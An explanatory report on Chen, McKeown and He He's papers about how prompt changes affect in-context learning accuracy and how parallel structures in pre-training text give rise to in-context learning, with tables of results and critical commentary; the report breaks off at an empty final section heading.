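# Kathleen McKeown's research on in-context learning with Yanda Chen and He He

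## In-context learning and the two papers

In-context learning is a language model's ability to learn a task from a few solved examples in its prompt, without any change to the model. For example, someone can classify a film review as positive or negative by giving the model two labeled reviews, followed by the unlabeled one, and taking the model's continuation as the label.

Yanda Chen, Chen Zhao, Zhou Yu, Kathleen McKeown and He He, researchers at Columbia University and New York University (NYU), wrote two papers about this ability. In *On the Relation between Sensitivity and Accuracy in In-Context Learning*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2023) studied how easily a model's answers change when the prompt changes, and whether answers that change easily are more often wrong. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022) posted a first version more than a year before the paper appeared in December 2023 in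 the Findings of EMNLP, a companion volume to a large conference on natural language processing. In *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) looked for the source of the ability in the text that models train on. That paper appeared at the 2024 annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL).

### How a prompt produces a label

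A language model reads text as tokens: common words, pieces of rarer words, punctuation marks. Given a run of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. It acquires this skill in pre-training, the first and largest training stage, in which a training algorithm takes the model through a very large body of text and keeps adjusting its weights (the numbers inside the model that fix its output). Each adjustment makes the token that really came next a little more probable. In symbols, pre-training looks for the weights *w* that maximise the sum of

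log *p*(*a*ᵢ | *a*₁ … *a*ᵢ₋₁; *w*)

over every position *i* in the text, where *a*ᵢ is the token at that position and *a*₁ … *a*ᵢ₋₁ are the tokens before it in the same context window. The context window is the stretch of text that the model reads at once. For the GPT-2 models in the 2024 paper it was 1,024 tokens, very roughly 750 English words, and nothing outside it can affect the prediction.

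Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data. It changes the weights again, usually to make the model better at one kind of task. In-context learning needs no such step. Take this prompt:

> A warm and very funny film. Positive review? Yes.
> The plot made no sense at all. Positive review? No.
> I want my two hours back. Positive review?

The first two lines are in-context examples, each a solved input-output pair, and the third is the test input. The model computes probabilities for the next token, as usual. Suppose (the figures are invented) that it gives "No" a probability of 0.45 and "Yes" 0.15, with the other 0.40 spread over the rest of its vocabulary. The experimenter compares only the two labels, and "No" has the higher probability, so the predicted label is negative. Dividing each of the two probabilities by their sum gives 75 percent and 25 percent, which is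 convenient for measuring confidence and doesn't change the prediction. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-learning via Language Model In-context Tuning*, explain the procedure with a film-review prompt of this kind.

The general rule, in the notation of the sensitivity paper, is

*f*(*x*, *I*, *S*, *σ*) = the label *y* with the highest *p*(*y* | *x*, *I*, *S*, *σ*).

Here *x* is the test input, *I* is an instruction describing the task, *S* is the set of in-context examples and *σ* is their order. The order has its own symbol because it turns out to matter.

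### The two puzzles

Swapping the first two lines of the prompt above may change a language model's answer, although the task and the evidence about it stay the same and a sensible labeller would not change theirs. One known cause is recency bias, which Tony Zhao and others described in 2021. Models tend to favour the label closest to the test input, and the swap changes that label from "No" to "Yes". Two examples have only two possible orders, but five have 120, and a user normally tries one of them. Rewording the instruction can also change the answer.

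By 2022 nearly everyone in the field acknowledged this fragility, and several groups were trying to reduce it by fine-tuning models to answer consistently or by searching for prompts that worked well. Chen and colleagues thought a more basic question was still open: when is a prediction sensitive, and what does its sensitivity correlate with? The question matters to users because a changed answer can warn them of an error only if answers change more often on questions the model gets wrong. Chen and colleagues found that they do, and used this finding to build a method that withholds unstable answers.

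The other puzzle is how the ability arises. Pre-training text consists of web pages, news reports, forum posts and the like, and hardly any of it looks like a list of solved examples followed by an unsolved one. A model usually does best on text that resembles its training text, so it should struggle with prompts in this format. Earlier experiments had shown that transformers (the network design behind these models) can acquire in-context learning when researchers train them directly on sequences of solved examples, but did not explain how a model acquires it from ordinary prose.

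Chen and colleagues proposed that ordinary prose contains a looser substitute, which they called parallel structure. This is a pair of phrases in one context window that follow the same template, so that learning one helps to predict the other. Corrupting such phrases in the training text cut in-context learning accuracy by about half. In this second paper they varied the training text, whereas in the first they had kept the models fixed and varied the prompts.

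Both papers used models that were small even when the papers came out. GPT-2, from 2019, has up to about 1.5 billion weights, and GPT-Neo and GPT-J, from 2021, have 2.7 billion and 6 billion. The papers' accuracy figures are therefore out of date. The two puzzles do not depend on those figures, but the answers may not hold for larger models.

### The researchers

McKeown is the Henry and Gertrude Rothschild Professor of Computer Science at Columbia, where she has taught since 1982. She works in natural language processing, and her Columbia page, *Kathleen McKeown*, gives text summarisation and language generation as her main interests. According to Young (2025), in *Kathleen McKeown Speaks the Language of Mentorship*, she was the first woman to gain tenure at Columbia's engineering school and the founding director of the university's Data Science Institute. In-context learning is a fairly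 small part of her career, which began decades before large language models.

He He is an associate professor of computer science and data science at NYU. According to her NYU profile (*He He*), her recent research is on how to understand large language models and make them more trustworthy, and on how people interact with AI.

Chen linked the two universities. He He's group page, *PhD students*, lists Chen as a 2024 PhD whom she advised with McKeown and Yu, and who is now a member of technical staff at the AI company Anthropic. McKeown (2025) gives the same year and employer in her CV, *Kathleen McKeown*. Zhao was a postdoctoral researcher in He He's group until 2023 and then became an assistant professor at NYU Shanghai. Chen is the first author of both papers, and all five authors share credit for the findings.

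### Two earlier papers

Some of the same people had already worked on in-context learning in different groups, both times trying to improve it through training.

The first paper, the one with the film-review prompt, appeared at ACL in 2022. Chen wrote it during a summer internship at Amazon's AWS AI, with Ruiqi Zhong, Sheng Zha, George Karypis and He He; McKeown was not an author. It proposes in-context tuning, which trains a model directly to use solved examples well, on the grounds that pre-training never rewards this. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a pre-trained model on many tasks at once. Each training input was a full prompt: an instruction, a few solved examples and a test input. Training adjusted the weights to make the correct label more probable. At test time, the weights were frozen and the model received new tasks only through the prompt.

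They tried this on two collections of tasks. LAMA tests factual knowledge by having the model fill in the missing half of a fact, and BinaryClfs is a set of yes-or-no classification tasks. On BinaryClfs, GPT-2 Large with five in-context examples went from 58.3 to 69.8 on a scale where guessing scores 50, so the untuned model had been doing only slightly better than chance. The authors also split the variance in accuracy into the parts due to the wording of the instruction, the choice of examples and the order of examples. The part due to order fell as follows:

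| Model and task collection | Order variance, untuned | Order variance, tuned |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base, LAMA | 1.82 | 0.66 |
| BERT-Large, LAMA | 2.14 | 0.61 |
| GPT-2 Medium, BinaryClfs | 9.26 | 1.41 |
| GPT-2 Large, BinaryClfs | 8.84 | 1.58 |

That is a sixfold reduction (83 percent) on BinaryClfs and a 68 percent reduction on LAMA. Because variance is a squared quantity, a sixfold drop means the typical swing in the score shrank by a factor of about two and a half. Tuning helped less with the choice of examples (40 percent on BinaryClfs, 56 on LAMA) and least with the wording of instructions (19 percent on LAMA). All the models had fewer than a billion weights.

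Order variance describes accuracy on a whole task, while the later sensitivity paper, from 2023, counts flips in single answers. A model could score 70 percent under every order but get a different 30 percent wrong each time, so its order variance would be zero even though many single answers flipped. A user deciding whether to trust one particular answer needs the count of flips.

The second paper, *In-context Learning Distillation* (2022), is by Yukun Huang, Chen, Yu and McKeown, all then at Columbia. He He was not an author. Distillation is a standard way to shrink a model by training a small "student" model to reproduce the output probabilities of a large "teacher". In this paper, the student also saw a prompt full of solved examples and was trained to match the teacher's probabilities for the answer. It was trained on the true answers too, which the researchers gave gradually less weight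 as training went on. They could also add ordinary next-token prediction on web text.

Their headline result is a student model that kept 91.4 percent of its teacher's performance while being 13.4 times smaller. That figure comes from LAMA, where a student with 25 million weights scored 52.4 and a teacher with 336 million scored 57.3, counting a prediction as right if the correct word was among the model's ten best guesses. If only the best guess counts, the scores are 18.5 and 25.6, and the student keeps about 72 percent. Both models had also been fine-tuned on 32 labelled examples from each test task, so the result reflects a good deal of ordinary training as well as in-context learning. When the test tasks were wholly new, distillation still helped, but by only a point or two in most comparisons.

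One side result is relevant to the later question of where in-context learning comes from. Huang and colleagues cut the training data to an eighth in two ways. Performance fell by about 2 percent when they kept all the tasks but used an eighth of the examples from each, and by more than 10 percent when they kept only an eighth of the tasks. A model trained this way seems to gain more from the variety of tasks than from the number of examples of each.

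### Why they studied it

"On the Relation between Sensitivity and Accuracy in In-Context Learning" gives trust as its practical motive. It names healthcare and legal systems as high-stakes settings where a model should be able to withhold an answer that is likely to be wrong. It points out that the usual approach, training a separate model to decide when to abstain, requires far more labelled data than a user with a handful of examples has. The paper's experiments use ten datasets covering sentiment, emotion, topic classification and question answering, so they include no tests in medicine or law.

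In the 2024 paper, Chen and colleagues wrote that they studied the source of in-context learning because knowing it may help to explain other abilities that emerge from pre-training and to "predict when they might fail". They also hoped it would help developers put together better training text.

Members of the group have since followed up on both concerns. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025), Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, including McKeown, started from the same problem, that slight changes to a prompt can change the output in unexpected ways. They tested whether a model's explanation of its answer helps people predict what it will do with a related input. The explanations helped with news summaries but left much room for improvement with medical suggestions.

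At Anthropic, Chen again altered training text, this time to remove a dangerous ability. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pre-training data and trained models from scratch on the rest. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test of such knowledge fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing would score 25 percent, so the filter removed a third of the model's margin over chance. Performance on general knowledge, code and prose did not drop significantly.

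## Whether predictions that change with the prompt are more often wrong

Chen and colleagues tested whether unstable answers are more often wrong by running two models, GPT-J-6B and GPT-Neo-2.7B, on ten classification datasets, including WikiQA, which involves answering questions. They used four in-context examples in every prompt, because performance levelled off beyond four, and averaged the results over five random draws of examples.

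The researchers changed the prompts in three ways. They replaced the instruction with others that people had written for the same task, about seven per task. They automatically generated twenty edited versions of the instruction, ten by deleting a random fifth of its tokens and ten with a paraphrasing model. They also shuffled the four examples.

Shuffling the examples in the prompt doesn't change the task, but the other changes may. For instance, one human-written instruction is to say whether a product review is positive, and another is to say whether the reviewer would recommend the product. A careful person could answer those differently, so some of the changed predictions the study counted may be reasonable.

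The measure of instability is the share of altered prompts that change the predicted label:

sensitivity = (1/|*P*|) × Σ **1**[*f*(*x*, *I*, *S*, *σ*) ≠ *f*(*x*, *I*′, *S*′, *σ*′)]

*P* is the set of altered prompts, the sum runs over all of them, and **1**[…] equals 1 when the labels from the original and altered prompts differ and 0 when they match. Suppose the model labels a film review negative with the original prompt. If four of six altered prompts also give negative and two give positive, the sensitivity is 2/6, or about 0.33. A user can compute the sensitivity without knowing the correct label, because the formula doesn't use it.

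### How label bias hides instability

A model that answers "no" to everything has a sensitivity of zero. Real models come close to this because of label bias, a tendency to favour one answer label regardless of the prompt. On WikiQA, GPT-J changed its label for only 1 percent of the alternative human instructions before a correction for label bias, and for 45 percent after it.

Chen and colleagues tried two such corrections. Contextual calibration gives the model a prompt with an empty or meaningless test input, such as "N/A". If the model puts 80 percent on "no" for that input, the method rescales the label probabilities to make them equal, and applies the same rescaling to real inputs. Prototypical calibration runs the model on 1,000 unlabelled inputs, groups the resulting probabilities into clusters and matches each cluster to a label. A new input takes the label of the cluster it most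 likely belongs to. A review with 75 percent on "no" could be labelled "yes" if most reviews get 90 percent or more on "no".

The table gives averages over the ten datasets. The last column, which the next part explains, uses prototypical calibration.

| Model and change | Raw sensitivity | Contextual calibration | Prototypical calibration | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, human instructions | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.43 | −0.39 |
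| GPT-J, automatic edits | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.33 | −0.38 |
| GPT-J, example order | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.32 | −0.40 |
| GPT-Neo, human instructions | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.50 | −0.39 |
| GPT-Neo, automatic edits | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.37 | −0.28 |
| GPT-Neo, example order | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.38 | −0.35 |

Both corrections raise the average in every row, which supports the authors' view that earlier work had underestimated sensitivity. The size of the underestimate is much less clear, because prototypical calibration nearly doubles the figures overall while contextual calibration adds only about a third. The effect also varies by dataset. On AG News, a topic-sorting task for news stories, prototypical calibration lowered GPT-J's sensitivity to human instructions from 0.46 to 0.34. Presumably some rewordings there had changed predictions by shifting the model's bias, and the correction removed those changes.

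### What the correlation is worth

The correlations in the table are Pearson coefficients, which run from −1 to 1. Negative values mean that sensitive predictions were more often wrong. The averages lie between −0.28 and −0.40, but the coefficients vary widely across datasets. For GPT-J with shuffled examples, the coefficient was −0.82 on DBPedia, a dataset for classifying encyclopedia entries. On WikiQA with human instructions it was +0.04, so sensitivity there did not help identify wrong predictions.

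Squaring −0.40 gives 0.16, so sensitivity accounts for about 16 percent of the variance in whether predictions are right. A correlation of this size can still be useful. If half of all predictions were stable and half of all predictions were correct, a correlation of −0.40 would mean that 70 percent of the stable predictions were right, compared with 30 percent of the unstable ones. Knowing whether a prediction was stable would therefore help a user, although 30 percent of the stable ones would still be wrong.

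Part of the correlation is arithmetic, because a prediction that flips can't be right under every prompt. In the film review example, five of the seven prompts give negative and two give positive. Suppose the majority label on such reviews is right 80 percent of the time, as often as on reviews where all seven prompts agree. A user with one of the five prompts sees the label flip under two of the other six, and is right 80 percent of the time. A user with one of the remaining two prompts sees it flip under five of the other six, and is right 20 percent of the time. Average accuracy over the seven prompts is 63 percent, against 80 percent for the unanimous reviews. This produces a negative correlation between flips and accuracy even though the majority label is equally reliable on both kinds of review.

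In that invented case, high sensitivity would mean that the user's prompt gives a different answer from most other prompts, and taking the majority answer would fix the problem. If the majority answer were also less reliable on unstable questions, not answering would make more sense. The reported correlations don't show which of these is true.

Stability doesn't guarantee any level of accuracy either. Sadrieh's master's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), is about training models to respond consistently to different phrasings. One model trained this way gave the same wrong answer to a question about cause and effect under every template. Sadrieh's main measure of instability leaves out questions that a model does badly on under all phrasings, because their low variance would otherwise make a poor model look robust.

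Chen and colleagues call their result "correlational but not causal". They suggest that a sensitive example may be an atypical case of the concept the prompt is meant to bring out, such as sentiment, and therefore harder. They didn't test this, and list the reason for the correlation as an open question.

### SenSel

Selective prediction means answering only when a confidence score passes a threshold, and otherwise abstaining. The authors' method, SenSel, uses sensitivity as the score:

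1. Run the original prompt, correct for label bias and record the label.
2. Do the same with each altered prompt.
3. Compute the share of altered prompts that changed the label. The confidence score is minus this share.
4. Give the original label if the score reaches the threshold, and abstain if it doesn't.

With the threshold at −0.2, SenSel would withhold the film-review label above, whose score is −0.33.

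They compared it with two standard scores that need only one prompt. MaxProb is the probability of the most likely label, which was 75 percent in the three-line prompt at the start of this report. Entropy uses the probabilities of all the labels and gives low confidence when they are spread evenly.

Any such method can look accurate by answering almost no questions, so a fair comparison has to cover many thresholds. Coverage is the share of questions answered. F1 measures accuracy by combining precision (the share of the model's "positive" labels that are right) with recall (the share of true positives it finds). As the threshold loosens, coverage rises and F1 usually falls. The area under the curve of F1 against coverage is the average F1 over all levels of coverage, here on a scale of 0 to 100.

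With human-written instructions, SenSel beat MaxProb by an average of 4.1 points on GPT-J and 5.0 on GPT-Neo. With shuffled examples and no instruction, the gains were 3.0 and 1.4. The paper describes SenSel as "consistently" better, which is true of these averages but not of every dataset. On WikiQA with human instructions, GPT-J scored 37.7 with SenSel, 39.7 with MaxProb and 40.2 with Entropy. With shuffled examples on GPT-Neo, SenSel scored below MaxProb by about six points on AG News and seven on film reviews. Single datasets also affect the averages heavily. With shuffled examples on GPT-J, the DBPedia score rose from 76.7 with MaxProb to 92.2 with SenSel, which accounts for about half of the 3.0-point average gain.

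SenSel takes more computation than the baselines, which made only one model call per question. It makes about seven calls per answer, one for each instruction, or 21 with the automatic edits. SenSel might have won simply because it sampled the model more often, and the 2023 experiments don't rule that out. It needs no labelled data beyond the in-context examples, whereas prototypical calibration needs 1,000 unlabelled inputs, which a user with a handful of examples may not have.

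### Later tests

Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) later tested that objection fairly directly in *Mapping from Meaning*. They put 1,000 trivia questions to GPT-3.5 and drew six answers to each, either six from one wording or one from each of six paraphrases. The answers were free text, with no labels to count, so the researchers turned each answer into a vector that represents its meaning and measured how widely the six vectors spread.

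A wide spread among a model's answers should signal an error. This was measured with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer shows more spread than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing would score 50 percent. AUROC was 79.0 percent with six samples of one wording and 84.9 percent with six paraphrases, with no loss of accuracy. The gain was smaller on a second question set, Natural Questions, where AUROC rose from 66.8 to 69.6 percent. Changing the wording therefore gives information about errors that repeated sampling misses, and the idea behind SenSel also applies to open-ended answers.

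Lu, Schuff and Gurevych (2023) report a much stronger correlation than Chen's, −0.88, in *How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?*, but they measured something different. They kept the prompt fixed and altered the input text, and each of their data points is the average for one model with one style of prompt. Averaging removes most of the noise from single questions, and it also brings in differences between models. If stronger models are both steadier and more accurate, the averages will correlate even if sensitivity is a poor guide to which of one model's answers to trust.

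The figure also depends on how the model picks tokens, and fell to −0.55 when the model always took the most probable one instead of sampling among several likely ones. Lu and colleagues infer that the labels' probabilities are close together on sensitive inputs, so a small change is enough to alter the prediction. If close probabilities were the whole explanation, MaxProb should catch the same cases as SenSel, but Chen's results suggest that it misses some of them.

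A more basic challenge is that the instability may come largely from how answers are scored. In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), Hua, Tang and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. Common scoring methods compare the probabilities of the answer options, much as the 2023 study did, or look for an exact form of words. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25 to 90 percent across templates when they compared probabilities, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. The standard deviation was half a percentage point when a second language model judged Gemma-2's written answers by meaning.

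This is good evidence that much reported sensitivity comes from the evaluation. But the same paper also shows that individual answers can flip between right and wrong while overall accuracy stays steady. Human annotators checked Gemma-2's written answers to 50 questions from GPQA, a harder science benchmark, under all 12 templates. For only 52 percent of the questions was the model either right under every template or wrong under every template. That share was 86 percent on ARC-Challenge and 73 percent over all six benchmarks. Hua and colleagues read these figures as a sign of robustness, which is fair for someone ranking models on a benchmark, but a user with one hard question may still get a right or wrong answer depending on the wording.

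Sadrieh adds that comparing probabilities can also hide sensitivity, because the correct option may stay slightly ahead of the others even when the text the model would write changes a good deal. The thesis measured written answers from four Llama and Qwen models. On average, 54 percent of the variability on single examples came from the pairing of a template with a particular example, so no fixed ranking of templates could explain it. Finding one good template for a task therefore leaves much of this variability, which is a reason to check each question separately, as SenSel does.

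### Which models are less sensitive

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) made the broadest recent comparison, covering 50 open models, in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*. They broke each model's score for the correct answer into contributions from groups of words, such as "green" and "hand", which together can mean a beginner. They then measured how much those contributions moved when small details of the prompt's format changed.

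Lower sensitivity was associated with fine-tuning on instructions, larger size, in-context examples, and a dense design. A dense model uses all its weights for every input, while a mixture of experts sends each input through only some parts of the network. Most of the benefit of in-context examples usually came with the first one. Sadrieh also found that models with around one billion weights or fewer varied several times as much on individual examples as models with eight billion.

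Studies disagree about the effect of fine-tuning. Cox and colleagues found that the chat version of Llama 2 was more sensitive to paraphrase than the base model, and that asking several paraphrases improved error detection much more for the chat version. They compared the spread of answers from one pair of 7-billion-parameter models, whereas Qin and colleagues compared the internal contributions of many pairs, so both results may be right. Qin's sample is far larger, and the pattern held when the prompts were paraphrased more freely. But Cox's measure is a more direct way to predict how a model's visible answers will behave.

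Qin and colleagues also found that most of the important internal contributions were unstable even when the answer stayed the same. So a model can reach the same label through quite different internal computations. Qin and colleagues did not test whether this instability predicts errors. If it does, counting label changes misses some of the information that could help predict them.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer a mechanism for why prompts with the same meaning produce different outputs. They tracked the internal representations of two such prompts from layer to layer, in language models of up to four billion weights. The models moved the two representations further apart, whereas an image classifier they examined brought pictures of the same class closer together through most of its layers. In a first-order approximation, the change in the log probability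 of the next token can't exceed the distance between the two representations multiplied by how strongly the output responds to such shifts, so a greater distance allows a larger change.

A high upper bound allows a large difference but doesn't guarantee one, so the bound alone doesn't prove the explanation. Liu and Chu therefore also removed the distance between internal states at a chosen layer, and sensitivity fell. This is causal evidence, though outputs would probably converge anyway once the internal states match. The result doesn't explain why sensitive answers are more often wrong.

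### Predicting changed answers from explanations

A user could also ask the model to explain its answer, then use the explanation to predict its answer to a related question, instead of running many altered prompts. Chen, McKeown and others tested how well this works in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023). If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. On yes-or-no questions, such expectations matched GPT-4's answers 81 percent of the time when it explained before answering and 84 percent when it explained afterwards, compared with about half for guessing. How convincing people found an explanation had almost no correlation (0.01) with how well it predicted the model's answers, so training models to give explanations that people like may not make them more predictable. In a later study of longer outputs, Limpijankit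 and colleagues measured what share of the points that an explanation led readers to expect appeared in the new output. For GPT-4 Turbo, it was 81 to 89 percent for news summaries but only 51 to 59 percent for medical suggestions. The medical figure is less certain because the automatic step that split explanations into separate points was only 57 percent accurate for medical suggestions, compared with 96 percent for news.

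## Removing parallel phrases from the training text

Chen and colleagues hypothesized in 2024 that in-context learning comes from parallel structures. To test this, they needed a definition of these structures that a program could apply to a large collection of web pages, and a way to damage the structures while leaving most of the text unchanged.

### What counts as a parallel structure

The paper's main example is a passage about deaths among newborn refugees in Gaza. One sentence contains the phrase "mortality rates again in 2015", and a later sentence begins "Infant mortality in 2013". Both phrases mention mortality and end with "in" and a year, so learning to predict the first year should help a model predict the second.

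Chen and colleagues write a phrase as a pair (*c*, *x*), where *x* is its last token and *c* is the text before it. Two phrases in the same context window form a parallel structure if they come from the same probability distribution over such pairs. The phrases may share only their grammar, like "We will estimate" and "it can be" from the same passage, which each have a subject, a modal verb and a main verb. They may also be related in meaning, like "among Palestine" and "in Gaza", which both name places in one region.

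Two phrases are too few for a statistical test of whether they come from the same distribution. The authors relied on a consequence instead: if two phrases are examples of the same task, training on one should usually improve prediction of the other. They scored a pair like this, with *f* marking the earlier phrase and *l* the later one:

1. Take a trained model with weights *w* and compute the probability it gives to *x*ₗ after *c*ₗ.
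2. Train the model on the earlier phrase for one step: *w*′ = *w* + *η*∇log *p*(*x*_f | *c*_f; *w*). The gradient ∇ is the direction in which changing the weights raises the log probability fastest, and the learning rate *η* sets the size of the step.
3. Compute the probability of *x*ₗ after *c*ₗ again, using the new weights.
4. Subtract: *α* = log *p*(*x*ₗ | *c*ₗ; *w*′) − log *p*(*x*ₗ | *c*ₗ; *w*).

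Suppose the model gives "2013" a probability of 0.02 before the step and 0.05 after it (both figures are invented). The score is log(0.05) − log(0.02) = log(2.5), or about 0.92 in natural logarithms. A score of zero means training on the earlier phrase made no difference, and a negative score means it made the later phrase harder to predict.

For a small step, *α* is roughly *η* times the dot product of the two phrases' gradients. Two phrases therefore score high when training on them moves the weights in the same direction, even if they don't share a template. For instance, training on a rare word probably makes that word more likely elsewhere in the article, whatever surrounds it. Chen and colleagues found that the high-scoring pairs included exact repeats, synonyms, pronouns followed by verbs, line breaks followed by a year, and basketball players followed by their positions.

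### Two shortcuts

A window of 1,024 tokens contains more than half a million pairs of positions where two phrases could end, and each phrase could also start in many places. Chen and colleagues made the search computationally feasible by fixing where phrases start. Every earlier phrase started at the beginning of the window, while every later phrase lay inside a 12-token segment, which kept it short enough for them to identify which token to corrupt.

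They also trained on earlier phrases in batches of 128, taking one averaged step per batch, which reduced the steps per window from about a thousand to about eight. Because all 128 phrases in a batch get the same score with a given later phrase, the method identifies a stretch of text that helps with the prediction but does not show which phrase in it is responsible.

To check the second shortcut, the researchers compared batched and unbatched scores on 10,000 randomly chosen windows. The correlation was 0.71, which they took to mean the scores are fairly robust. Squaring it gives 0.50, so the batched scores account for only about half of the variance in the unbatched ones. The program must have corrupted some tokens that exact scoring would have spared, and missed others. These mistakes probably weaken the measured effect rather than create it.

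### How the researchers damaged the text

Chen and colleagues took GPT-2 in four sizes, from 117 million to about 1.5 billion weights, and continued pre-training on OpenWebText, a public version of the text that GPT-2 first learned from. In the main condition, they replaced the last token of the later phrase in each high-scoring pair with a random token from the vocabulary, so "Infant mortality in 2013" might become "Infant mortality in sofa". They did this for the top 5, 10, 15 and 20 percent of pairs, and trained a separate model at each level.

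The researchers replaced these tokens with noise because GPT-2 could already learn from prompts, and they wanted it to "unlearn" that ability. Leaving the tokens in place but not training on them would have left the ability intact.

For comparison, they trained other models on either clean text or text with the same number of tokens corrupted at random positions. The random corruption was meant to show how much harm noise causes in general.

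Chen and colleagues used two further conditions to test rival explanations. Earlier researchers had linked in-context learning to n-gram repetition, the exact repetition of short runs of tokens, which is the simplest kind of parallel structure. To spare these repeats in one condition, Chen and colleagues excluded from corruption any pair of phrases that ended in the same two tokens, then corrupted the highest-scoring pairs among the rest. They did not exclude pairs that shared only their last token, so this condition also removed some single-word repeats.

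The other rival was long-range dependency, where distant text of any kind helps to predict a token. Its score compares two predictions of the same token *a*ᵢ:

*β* = log *p*(*a*ᵢ | everything earlier in the window) − log *p*(*a*ᵢ | the few tokens just before it)

Here the researchers corrupted tokens with a high *β* that were not part of a parallel structure. If in-context learning depended on distant text of any kind, this should harm it as much as corrupting the parallel phrases.

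### The tests

The nine test tasks were simple, because models of this size fail at most complex ones. Four used knowledge of English: changing a verb's form ("fly" to "flew"), turning adjectives into nouns and back, switching between upper and lower case, and labelling word pairs as synonyms or antonyms. Five used arbitrary strings of words: copying a string, copying its last word, checking whether a word appears in it, recognising palindromes and completing a pattern.

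Each prompt had 64, 96 or 128 in-context examples, compared with four in the sensitivity study. With 128 examples in a 1,024-token window, each can average at most eight tokens. GPT-4 wrote about 1,200 examples for each English task, and the authors checked 100 per task by hand and found no errors.

Scores are in percentage points above guessing, so a drop of half means that a model lost half of its margin over guessing, not half of its correct answers. In the largest model, corrupting the parallel phrases lowered the score for synonyms and antonyms from 30.5 to 19.1. If guessing is right half the time, accuracy fell from about 80 to 69 percent.

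### What happened to in-context learning

The table gives each model's average over the nine tasks. The percentages, calculated from the paper's scores, are changes relative to the same model trained on clean text. The last row gives the paper's own averages across the four sizes.

| Model | Clean text | Random noise | Parallel phrases corrupted | Same, repeats spared | Other long-range dependency corrupted |
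|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 22.4 | 17.3 (−23%) | 5.1 (−77%) | 7.3 (−67%) | 12.3 (−45%) |
| GPT-2 Medium | 34.8 | 34.9 (0%) | 16.7 (−52%) | 20.8 (−40%) | 28.1 (−19%) |
| GPT-2 Large | 38.6 | 42.6 (+10%) | 24.3 (−37%) | 28.6 (−26%) | 37.6 (−3%) |
| GPT-2 XL | 38.7 | 41.2 (+6%) | 24.0 (−38%) | 31.8 (−18%) | 37.6 (−3%) |
| Average change | | −1.5% | −51.1% | −37.9% | −17.5% |

Corrupting parallel phrases did the most harm at every model size, and far more than random noise did. The comparison with random noise is the paper's main evidence, and it strongly supports the claim that the position of the noise matters.

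The average change for random noise, −1.5 percent, is misleading, though, because it combines a 23 percent loss in the smallest model with gains in the two largest. The paper describes random noise as harmful, which is true only of GPT-2 Small. The gains are hard to explain, and they make clean text a questionable baseline for the larger models. GPT-2 Large's score for checking whether a word appears in a string rose from 17.5 to 22.8 when parallel phrases in its training text were corrupted, but it rose to 27.8 with random noise.

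Random noise is arguably the fairer baseline, since both groups of models then train on equally noisy text. The main result also holds against this baseline. Corrupting the parallel phrases lowered the score by 12 points for GPT-2 Small and by 17 to 18 points for each of the other three models. From the smallest model to the largest, these losses are 71, 52, 43 and 42 percent of the random-noise score.

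Leaving the exact repeats intact reduced the damage, but much of it remained, so repetition can't be the whole explanation. Repetition's share of the effect seems to grow with model size. Corrupting only the other parallel phrases caused most of the full loss in GPT-2 Small (67 of 77 percent), but less than half in GPT-2 XL (18 of 38 percent). The paper's claim that varied patterns matter, and not just repeats, rests on this condition, so it would be useful to know whether the trend continues in larger models.

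### Why the effect shrinks with size

Chen and colleagues write that the effect holds as models grow. It does, but it shrinks, relative to clean text, from 77 percent in the smallest model to 37 or 38 percent in the two largest. If model size were the reason for this decline, parallel structures might matter little in a model with hundreds of billions of weights.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of model size, because the researchers trained GPT-2 Small and Medium with a learning rate of 0.0003, and Large and XL with 0.0001. Each update therefore changed the larger models less, which could mean less unlearning. The learning rate can't explain the fall from 77 to 52 percent between Small and Medium, which had the same rate. But the next fall, from 52 to 37 percent, comes between Medium and Large, where the rate changes, and there is no further fall between Large and XL, which also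 had the same rate.

The choice of detector may also have affected the results. The researchers used GPT-2 Small for all the scoring, regardless of which model they trained, so they corrupted only the parallels that the smallest model could detect. A larger model may learn from subtler parallels, which would have stayed in the text. The experiment would then underestimate the effect in larger models. Repeating the detection with GPT-2 XL would test this.

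### Whether the models forgot the tasks instead

A model could fail these tests because it no longer picks up the task from the prompt, or because it can no longer do the task. A model that has lost English verb forms will not turn "fly" into "flew", even if it can infer the task from the examples. To distinguish these two causes, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the damaged models on 128 examples of each task and measured their accuracy, this time without subtracting the guessing rate.

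| Model | Random noise | Parallel phrases corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 50.4 | 49.9 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 54.0 | 53.9 |
| GPT-2 Large | 60.0 | 59.6 |
| GPT-2 XL | 62.1 | 62.4 |

The differences are half a point or less. The two groups of models learned the tasks equally well when fine-tuned, so the gap between them appears only when the examples are in the prompt. This good control rules out the least interesting explanation of the main result. Fine-tuning might have repaired some damage to the models' knowledge, so the control can't show that there was none, but the repair would have to work equally well at all four model sizes.

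### How far apart the phrases are

The two phrases in a detected pair were 343 tokens apart on average, with a median of 292. Chen and colleagues suggest that training on pairs this far apart may explain why models can use the early examples in a long prompt, and why more examples usually help.

This distance is roughly what chance would produce. Two positions picked at random from a 1,024-token window are about 341 tokens apart on average, with a median of about 300. The distance still fits the authors' suggestion, which requires only that many of the pairs be far apart, but it isn't evidence that parallel structures are especially long-range.

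### Whether the noise taught models to ignore the context

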